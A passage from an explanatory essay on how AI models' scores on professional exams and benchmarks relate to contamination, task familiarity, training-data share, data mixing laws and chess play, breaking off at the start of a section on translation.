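The bar exam is also an imperfect measure of legal skill. As Martínez points out, practicing lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions, and the exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state. Human candidates take it without notes, while a model trained on a vast amount of legal text is in effect taking an open-book exam. GPT-4 did worst on the essays, which are closer to real legal work.

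### Medical exams and later models

Researchers outside OpenAI found similar jumps on some medical exams. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (Meyer, Riese and Streichert, 2024) tested both models on 937 multiple-choice questions from three sittings of the German medical licensing exam, all held after the models' stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-3.5 answered 58% correctly and GPT-4 answered 85%. Compared with medical students who took the same exams, GPT-3.5 was at the 8.6th percentile, and GPT-4 was at the 92.8th, 99.5th and 92.6th in the three sittings.

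*Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance* reports results on a test for family doctors in training at the University of Toronto. GPT-3.5 scored 57.4%, almost the same as in Germany, but here that was close to the 321 trainees' mean of 56.9%. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, above the best trainee's 72.2%.

The same accuracy can therefore be near the bottom on one exam and average on another. The Toronto results also show why percentiles can jump so far between two models. The best trainee scored only 30.5 percentage points above the worst, and GPT-4 scored 25 points above GPT-3.5. An improvement of that size could move a model from below nearly all of the trainees to above them.

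The results in surgery were much less consistent. *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, a 2025 review, includes a study in which GPT-4 got 49% on a US exam for orthopaedic trainees, who scored 53–72% depending on their year of training. In another study in the review, GPT-4 averaged 70.2 on Turkish board exams, where candidates averaged 58.

Studies of this kind tend to lag behind the models. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training*, published in 2025, tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the year before, on Japan's surgical board exam. GPT-4o got 78% of the questions right, up from GPT-4's 55%, but human candidates averaged 90%. Even within one profession, AI can reach the human average in some specialties before others. GPT-4o did better than the candidates in cardiovascular surgery (98% against 91%) and in breast and endocrine surgery (93%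 against 90%), but much worse in thoracic surgery (63% against 88%).

Models in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these scores only show what models could do before 2025. Later models have almost certainly passed the median on at least some of the exams where GPT-4 fell below it. The AMC contests are early rounds in selecting the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems reaching gold-medal level on the Olympiad's questions.

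## Whether human exams were already covered by the training text

Anyone who has read an exam's questions in advance can score well without knowing much about the subject. GPT-4's exam scores might overstate its ability in the same way, because it was trained on a huge amount of internet text, and people post past papers and model answers online. How much the scores overstate its ability depends on what was in its training text.

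### Four kinds of overlap

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week", and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624 (3 × 2 × 2 × 52). A model's training text could have prepared it for this problem in four ways:

| What the training text contained | Example | What a correct answer shows |
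|---|---|---|
| The exact question | The problem about James, with its answer | Possibly nothing but memory |
| A close paraphrase | The same problem with "cousins" instead of "friends" | Possibly memory, plus the ability to recognise a reworded question |
| Practice at the question type | Other problems that turn weekly habits into yearly totals | The model can apply a familiar method to new numbers |
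| Only the subject matter | Explanations of multiplication, and ordinary writing about letters | The model can work out what the question requires and how to answer it |

Contamination means that the training text contained the test questions or close copies of them. It can make a score worthless. Task familiarity is practice at a type of question without having seen the test questions. A model with task familiarity has a real skill, but the skill may be narrow, and the model might fail at the same calculation when it comes up in the middle of a long email. A model that has read only about the subject gives the best evidence of general ability. (Experiments on how often terms appear in the training text address how much reading a subject takes.)

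A model may not recall the answer to a question that was in its training text. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, collected 594 word puzzles from a US radio programme whose transcripts, including the answers, are on the web. The best of the early-2025 models they tested, OpenAI's o1, solved only 61%. But even questions without answers can help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, cite earlier work in which having only the questions in the training text raised accuracy by 7–14% on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

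### What GPT-4's contamination check could detect

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for the exam questions. It removed spaces and symbols from both, picked three random 50-character pieces of each question, and flagged the question if any of the three appeared in the training text.

This works well for long questions. Suppose a training document contains a 300-character question with one word changed in the middle. There is only about a 1% chance that all three pieces include that word, so the check will almost always find the copy. It can fail on short questions. The problem about James is 80 characters long without spaces and punctuation, and every 50-character piece of it includes the word "friends", so the check would always miss a copy that had "cousins" instead. It would also miss a long question if someone had reworded every line.

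OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. It also didn't check the post-training data, which it thought was unlikely to contain any particular question because there was so little of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that models can also pick up test material from datasets derived from a benchmark.

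Some later checks are more thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. This is practical for a small training set but much harder when the training text covers a large part of the web.

Here is what OpenAI's check found for some multiple-choice sections:

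| Section | Questions flagged | GPT-4's score on flagged questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| AP US History | 64% | 94.3% | 100% |
| AP English Language | 53% | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| LSAT | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| AP World History | 27% | 100% | 92.5% |

On the LSAT and GRE Quantitative, GPT-4 did much worse on the flagged questions than on the rest, when it should have done better if it had mostly been reciting answers. Across all the exam sections, OpenAI found that removing flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results. The comparison is imperfect because the flagged questions may have been harder or easier than the others, and the others would include any paraphrases that the check missed.

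There's also little sign that contamination explains which exams GPT-4 did well on. The check flagged 92% of AP English Literature, where GPT-4 scored below most candidates, but none of the bar exam, where it improved most over GPT-3.5.

Some of the flags were probably false alarms. The check flagged every AP English essay question, but those questions came from 2022 exams, and nearly all of GPT-4's pretraining data predates October 2021. English exams quote from published writing, so the training data may have included the quoted passages but not the questions.

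OpenAI also disclosed two known overlaps. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results. OpenAI had also deliberately added material from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, another set of maths problems, to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning. These training sets consist of practice problems separate from the test questions, so GPT-4 had been trained on this type of question whether or not its training data included any of the test questions. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K's test questions, compared with GPT-3.5's 57.1%. OpenAI advised readers to treat this score as something between a true few-shot result and the result of training for that benchmark.

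### Freshly written copies of a benchmark

One way to detect memorised answers is to write new questions that are as similar as possible to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new problems without help from language models, kept the problems private, and matched them to GSM8K by number of steps and size of answer. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

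The new problems in GSM1k seem to match those in GSM8K closely. When Zhang and colleagues mixed one new problem with four from GSM8K, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 of the new problems and 4.07 of the old ones. If a model does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, harder problems are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

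Some models did worse on the new problems, with accuracy falling by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised the test. But the most capable models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

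Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has also seen the old ones. They find this more likely than that the developers of the best models filtered their data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Memorization may matter more in harder mathematics. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 42% of problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students, but was 30% less accurate on slightly altered versions.

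GSM1k is good evidence that the best models of 2024 could do school maths without having memorised the answers. But it copies GSM8K's style as well as its difficulty, so it can't show how these models would have done without practice at this type of problem.

### Datasets from before and after training

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) used release dates to look for the effects of practice. They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and several open models, on 16 classification tasks such as finding metaphors in news headlines. A model can score well on such a task by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of headlines contain no metaphor, for example, answering "no metaphor" every time scores 60%. Li and Flanigan therefore counted how often each model beat this baseline.

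The models beat the baseline significantly more often on datasets released before developers collected the models' training data than on newer ones. The researchers then prompted the models to generate examples of each task, and treated success as a sign that the model had seen the task in training. This left 51 combinations of model and newer dataset with no sign of earlier exposure. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

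At face value, this means the models could do almost none of these tasks without practice. The newer datasets don't seem to have been harder, since models trained specifically for each task did about equally well on old and new ones. But the study didn't include GPT-4, and fewer datasets were newer than the more recent models' training data, so older and weaker models make up most of the 51 combinations. The filter may also have removed some of the best performances, because a capable model could invent an example of a task it had never seen. The study is decent evidence that practice inflated some early few-shot scores, but weak evidence about GPT-4.

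Li and colleagues measured how well open models could compress text from each month between January 2017 and November 2023, without using any test questions. Compressing a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so this is the pretraining loss in different units. On BBC news, Meta's LLaMA and Llama-2 did about equally well until 2020, when most of LLaMA's training data ends. LLaMA then got worse quickly, while Llama-2 held steady until its cutoff in September 2022 and declined sharply afterwards.

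The models did much better on new scientific papers than on recent news. News is full of unpredictable names and events, whereas a new paper has more in common with older ones. Law and biology exams mostly test settled knowledge, so new exams are probably closer to the scientific papers than to the news.

### Equal practice before the test

If some models have had more practice than others, a researcher can give them all the same practice and retest them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to say they were adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

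The researchers then trained all the models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models led by only about half a point on each test. The older models had gained far more from the training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

In another experiment, the researchers changed only the format of two tests, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions. Both tests normally check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation, and in this format the newer models did no better than the older ones. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D and had the models choose a letter, the newer models did much better than the older ones. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have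 done better in both formats, so they seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions instead.

Law, biology and economics exams all use multiple-choice questions, so a model that learns the format can improve on all three without learning more about the subjects. This could make progress look more simultaneous than it is. Unfamiliarity with the format may be part of the reason GPT-3 did little better than chance on the bar exam's multiple-choice half. Learning the format probably explains much less of the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 was already above the human median on several exams with many multiple-choice questions.

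Scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute after every model had received the same practice, so larger training runs gave models more than familiarity with the test. Practising on 600,000 maths problems may also teach a model some mathematics as well as the format, so equal practice could hide differences in what the models knew beforehand.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) replace the practice set with reinforcement learning on the test itself. They first train a model on one question with a known answer. The model then answers each test question repeatedly, and training rewards the answers that match its most common answer to that question. This second stage doesn't use the correct answers.

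Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, although a version that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead. To check whether the procedure worked by fitting each model to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel also trained the models on half of a test and scored them on the other half, with almost the same results.

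Unfamiliarity can also make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first on a test of diagnosing patients from clinical records, but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of training. Their experiments on mathematics mostly used small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, so a larger model might need less practice to perform as well as it can.

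### Exams newer than the training data

The best protection against contamination is an exam written after the model was trained, because this guards against paraphrases as well as exact copies. The German medical exams that Meyer and colleagues used nearly meet this standard, since they were newer than the models' stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4's large lead over GPT-3.5 on these exams can't have come mainly from memorising them, although a few questions might have been in GPT-4's training data, which included a small amount of text from after the cutoff.

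The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test of the same kind. It sets six new problems every year and requires written proofs, so skill at multiple-choice questions doesn't help. In 2025, the contest's coordinators gave Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think 35 points out of 42 for solving five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, but its graders were three former medallists whom OpenAI had recruited. Proofs can earn partial credit, so the choice of grader matters, much as it did for GPT-4's bar exam essays.

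A model tested on new problems may still have practised on similar ones. Google DeepMind said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other maths problems and some general tips on approaching Olympiad questions. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model could solve new problems of a familiar type, but weaker evidence of what it had learned from pretraining alone.

### ARC-AGI-3

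ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is also meant to remove familiarity. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so an AI system has to experiment to discover the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments, but very little text on the web resembles them.

The best scores verified by the ARC Prize Foundation rose quickly:

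| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages the information available to the model. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The two September scores are from the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

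The scores from March are a reason not to read too much into exam results. Models far stronger than GPT-4 scored close to zero on tasks that people could do without any special training. The harness may explain some of this, for example if a model lost track of what it had already tried, but the contrast with scores on professional exams is still striking.

The September scores show that AI systems can now do well in environments of this kind, but not that they learned to do so from general text. Developers had known the format for months and could have trained on similar games. Keeping the test environments private prevents contamination but not this kind of practice, so even a test designed to be unfamiliar may soon become familiar.

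### Human candidates also practise

Law students also work through past papers, and nobody thinks this invalidates their results. The percentiles in OpenAI's report compare GPT-4 with people, most of whom had prepared for their exams, so it would be strange to insist that the model have no preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also treat this kind of training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They object only to comparing models that have had different amounts of it. If the question is only whether a model can pass, it matters little that it may get far more practice than any person could.

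The reply is much less convincing when people use an exam score to predict how well a model would do a job. A bar exam can leave out most of a lawyer's work because people who have the skills it tests tend to have the others too. Someone who can analyse a contract dispute on paper can usually notice that a client has sent the wrong document, or remember what was agreed at last week's meeting. A model that learned mainly from text may have the first skill without the others. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in so many fields.

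Training a model heavily on exam-style questions can make this problem worse, because its score may rise while the skills that the exam leaves out stay the same. This can also happen to people who cram, but they bring years of other experience to the job. To find out whether exam scores predict a model's performance at work, researchers have to test the same models on exams and on real tasks.

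## How a domain's share of training data affects when models reach human level

A model tends to do better on subjects that its training text covers often, even if it has read none of the test questions. If this effect is strong, models should reach human level later in a domain with a tiny share of the training data than in one with a large share, even though the same model learns both.

### How frequency affects accuracy

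Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that a language model multiplied more accurately when the numbers were common in its training text, even though questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and "What is 23 times 18?" call for the same method. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, they tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. They could count how often each number appears in its training text because that text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They had the model multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt. It got 35.9% of the answers right on average, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the least common tenth.

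Some of this gap probably exists because common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply: 10 × 18 is easier than 87 × 18. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times, so the model didn't lack examples of them. The gap was also only 16.8 points where the model averaged 88.2%, and it nearly vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Frequency seems to matter less once a model has mostly learned a method.

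A model's recall of a fact depends more directly on how often the fact appears in its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

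People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

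The Pythia models show when the effect appears, because they were all trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy became linked to how often terms appeared in the training data only about 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. Smaller models mostly failed however common the terms were. In multiplication, the larger models' accuracy gap between common and rare numbers then widened as training continued.

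The same models also give some evidence about broader skills. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, matched phrases in test questions with phrases in their answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training document. In all but the smallest models, more matches went with better performance on translation, TriviaQA, the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K maths problems. (The models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so for that test the researchers scored how closely the models' working resembled a reference solution.)

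They then checked whether the probabilities the models gave to answers correlated with the phrase counts. On TriviaQA the correlation was above 0.35 for one of the measures, but translation and GSM8K showed no significant correlation. Relevant text therefore seems to help with both facts and skills, but a model that has learned a skill does more than repeat common pairs of phrases.

### Likely answers and unusual tasks

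*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that a model trained on next-token prediction will also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer. One test uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

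Training a model to reason reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common tasks and rare versions of them, such as sorting a list into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order, until the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word on the list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

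o1 also sometimes needed more tokens to do equally well. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the first letter, but used far more tokens. A reasoning model may therefore reach human level at a rare task earlier than expected from its training data, but use more tokens per answer.

*Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-2 and two other models on hundreds of nouns by comparing the probabilities of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk". The models handled some nouns consistently better than others, but a noun's frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation. Nouns that appeared about 100 times did as well as nouns that appeared a million times.

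A plausible explanation is that all nouns share the same rule. Almost every English sentence gives the model practice at subject-verb agreement, so for a new noun the model only has to learn whether it is singular or plural. If so, the amount of text in a domain is a good guide to how well a model knows the domain's facts, but a poor guide to skills it can learn from other text. A model might need to read a lot of tax law to know the rules on pension contributions, but much less to follow an argument about them.

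### Data mixing laws

Developers want to know how a change in the mixture will affect each domain without training a large model on every possible mixture. A data mixing law is a formula for this, which they fit to small training runs and then use to predict the loss of larger ones. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, propose the following formula for the loss on a chosen domain:

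L = E + 1/(C₁w₁^γ₁ + C₂w₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the data shares, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimate the formula's other parameters from the small runs. A large value of C₁ means that text from domain 1 greatly lowers the loss on the chosen domain. Domain 1 can differ from the chosen domain, so the formula allows for transfer.

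Suppose a model trains on a mixture of legal and web text, and we want to predict its loss on legal text. With invented values of C = 10 for legal text, C = 1 for web text and γ = 0.5 for both, the term that depends on the mixture is 0.76 when legal text has a 0.1% share, 0.50 at 1% and 0.24 at 10%. Each tenfold increase in the share lowers the loss by about 0.26, although the second increase takes far more legal tokens than the first.

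Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained on seven kinds of text, and tested it on models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The average error in the predicted loss was 0.31% for C4 (a collection of web text), 1.17% for code from GitHub and 2.09% for scientific papers from arXiv. That's accurate enough to help choose a mixture. But each kind of text had at least about a 10% share in the runs used for fitting, so the result is weak evidence about a domain with a share of 0.01%. The formula also predicts loss rather than exam scores, and a small error in the loss could still correspond to a large error in a score.

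Researchers have proposed several competing formulas. An earlier one replaces the mixture term with an exponential function of the domains' shares. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) finds that this formula is simple to fit but introduces errors because it ignores how the mixture interacts with model size and the amount of data.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) tries to explain why such laws work. Dai and Zheng extend the quantization model to several domains and assume that the domains share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, while their rare skills are mostly separate. The rare skills then compete for the model's limited capacity, and a domain with a larger share of the training data gets more of that capacity. Dai and Zheng report that their theory fits measured losses better than earlier formulas, with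 fewer adjustable parameters.

If they are right, a small share of the training data slows progress more near the top of the human range than near the bottom. Beginners in different domains rely on much the same basic skills, which a model can learn from any text, but experts depend on specialised knowledge. In a domain with little text, models might therefore reach beginner level at nearly the same time as in other domains but expert level much later, which would lengthen the domain's traversal time.

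### How long a small share delays arrival

A simple model shows how a difference in share becomes a delay in years. Suppose that a domain reaches human level once a training run includes 1 billion tokens from it. A domain with a 0.01% share contributes only 30 million tokens to a run of 300 billion, which was the size of GPT-3's, but it contributes 1 billion to a run of 10 trillion. If training data grows threefold a year, the domains arrive as follows:

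| Data share | Size of run that includes 1 billion tokens from the domain | Years after the 300-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 billion tokens | already there |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 10 trillion tokens | 3.2 |
| 0.001% | 100 trillion tokens | 5.3 |

Each tenfold reduction in a domain's share delays human-level performance by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The delay is the same whether human level takes 100 million tokens or 10 billion, as long as both domains need the same number. A threefold difference in share causes a delay of one year. If law, biology and economics have shares within a factor of three of each other and need similar amounts of text, then in this model they reach human level within about a year of each other, even with no transfer between them.

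Some evidence supports a fixed requirement, at least for facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies when models form simple, consistent internal representations of relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. A model with 7 billion weights reliably had one once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training. A model from the same family with 1 billion weights needed about 4,000. If larger models generally need fewer examples, delays will be shorter than in the table, because developers usually increase model size along with the data.

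Recall of individual facts looks more gradual. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of the same 7-billion-weight model. By the end of training, the chance of recalling a fact rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency (a correlation of 0.93), with no obvious frequency at which recall jumped. Human level in a profession presumably depends on thousands of facts and skills of varying rarity, so any single figure for the number of tokens required is at best a rough average.

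The growth rate is easier to check. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the datasets used to train language models were growing 3.7-fold a year. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives about 36 trillion for Qwen3. That 120-fold increase in about five years works out to a somewhat lower rate of 2.6-fold a year. A tenfold difference in share delays arrival at human level by 1.8 years at the first rate and 2.4 years at the second, so the assumption of threefold growth was reasonable for this period.

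Transfer shortens the delay because models also learn about a domain from related text. For example, one domain might make up 0.1% of the training data and another 0.01%. If a further 2% is related to both, and each related token is worth a hundredth of a token from the domain itself, the related text adds the equivalent of 0.02% to each share. The effective shares are then 0.12% and 0.03%, so the gap shrinks from tenfold to fourfold.

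Repetition can also help a domain that has little text. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, cite earlier work in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as good as new text. If developers go through the smaller domain four times and everything else once, its effective share rises from 0.01% to 0.04%. The table below shows the remaining delay:

| Assumption | Gap in effective share | Delay at 2.6-fold growth | At threefold growth | At 3.7-fold growth |
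|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10-fold | 2.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Transfer | 4-fold | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Four passes | 2.5-fold | 1.0 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| Both | 2-fold | 0.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

The amount of transfer here is made up, and the modest gains in the code experiments are a reason not to assume much more. But the table shows that two fairly ordinary effects could together cut a two-year delay to several months.

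The calculation is most likely to fail when a domain runs out of text. If people have written only 30 million tokens about a subject, training on them four times is equivalent to training on about 120 million, and each further pass adds less. The domain never reaches the equivalent of a billion tokens, however large the training run. Developers would have to commission or generate new text, or rely on transfer from other domains.

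Zhou and colleagues mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with a much larger supply of web text and looked for the Wikipedia share that gave the lowest loss on similar articles. The best share fell as the training run got longer, because keeping the same share meant repeating the articles more often. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, a trial run with a sixteenth of the tokens gave an estimate of the best share that was off by 85 percentage points. The error fell to 10 points when they shrank the Wikipedia dataset along with the run, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would.

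In Shukor and colleagues' formula, the mixture term doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, D, so training on more tokens never removes the disadvantage of a small share. More tokens lower a different term, which might not be enough to reach a given level. The researchers also tried a version in which the mixture changes how much a model benefits from more data. On large models, it predicted the loss on scientific papers better but the loss on books, code and web text worse, so the experiments don't settle how far growth can make up for a small share.

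### Chess as a natural experiment

Chess is a useful test because it has a clear scale of human skill and OpenAI has disclosed something about the data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. OpenAI kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher, well above a beginner's rating of about 800, so someone had chosen to include chess, and good chess in particular.

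OpenAI's models varied oddly in strength at chess. In September 2023 the company released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 made to complete text instead of chat. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its chess rating at about 1750, although it attempted an illegal move in roughly one game in six. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested it and a range of other models against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played very well, while all the others, including the newer GPT-4o and open models with up to about 70 billion weights, played terribly.

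General ability can't explain this, because GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at nearly everything else. Data share is a more promising explanation for the weakness of the open models, which were probably trained on fewer and worse games. A model also doesn't have to be large to play passable chess. The researcher Adam Karvonen trained a model with 50 million weights only on chess games, and it reached a rating of about 1300.

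But data share probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o played so badly, since OpenAI presumably gave it chess games too. In a follow-up, Dynomight got much better play from GPT-4o by giving it a few examples and having it write out all the moves so far before choosing the next. GPT-4o had apparently gained some skill in pretraining that the chat format, or the post-training behind it, made hard to reach. Chess is good evidence that chosen data can produce a skill, but we can't tell from it how much data that takes, because OpenAI hasn't published how many games any of these models saw.

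Later general models can reason about a position before moving, but that didn't immediately make them strong players. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models on the data-science site Kaggle, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that o3 was playing at a rating of around 1200 and Grok 4 at around 800. The strongest models of 2026 may well play much better. But two years after GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, far more capable models were apparently playing worse chess than it had. The order in which skills reach a given human level can therefore depend on details of training that have little to do with general progress.

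### How neutral the mixture is

When developers collect text from the web without much selection, their models learn from roughly whatever people have written. Kandpal and colleagues compared four large collections and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Developers who rely on such collections will tend to produce models with the same gaps, even if they never share data.

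Developers of recent models select their training data much more heavily. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a final mixture of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. A random sample of the web would not have these proportions. The team classified web pages by topic, reduced the weight of over-represented topics such as entertainment, and compared mixtures in small training runs. OpenAI similarly added mathematics practice problems to GPT-4's training data.

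In the simple model above, raising the share of code from 5% to 17% would mean models reach human level at coding about 1.1 years sooner, assuming threefold growth. Some of the simultaneous progress in coding, mathematics and other subjects may therefore have happened because developers chose to speed up the subjects that would otherwise have lagged. Developers may also have favoured code and mathematics because they expected those skills to transfer, in which case the larger share would help other domains too.

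Raising a small domain's share of the training data from 0.01% to 0.1% makes models reach human level in it 2.1 years sooner. This takes so little from the rest of the mixture that it delays every other domain by only about seven hours. If a domain with plenty of good text still lags for years, it is probably because no developer has thought it worth including more of that text.

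## Translation learned without translation training

Developers used to build translation systems by training them on millions of sentences paired with their translations. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, claimed that a Microsoft system of this kind had matched professional translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) rejected the claim. The professionals' translations contained significantly fewer errors, and the apparent tie depended on who the raters were and on showing them single sentences. Raters who don't see the whole article can't notice, for example, that the system has translated one name in two ways. At WMT, an annual machine translation competition, systems seemed to match or beat people in three translation directions in 2019. *Reassessing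 Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019* (2020) repeated that evaluation with more context and better raters, and rejected all the claims except parity from English to German.

Those systems could only translate. GPT-3 and other general language models can translate too, although their developers didn't set out to train them on matched sentences.

### How a text predictor learns to translate

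A museum's web page might have the sentence "Le musée est fermé le lundi" followed by "The museum is closed on Mondays". A model that predicts from the English alone might give "Mondays" a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. A model that has learned what "lundi" means might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Learning to translate therefore lowers the pretraining loss on this page, just as learning to add lowers it on a page of sums. On pages like this, pretraining trains the model to predict the translation given the original, which is also how a dedicated translation system is trained.

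A model could also learn from weaker clues, such as an English essay that discusses a French novel without translating any of it. French and English share an alphabet and many similar words, and people write about museums and opening hours in much the same way in both languages. A model that has learned each language separately might therefore need only a few translations to connect them.

### The bilingual text in PaLM's training data

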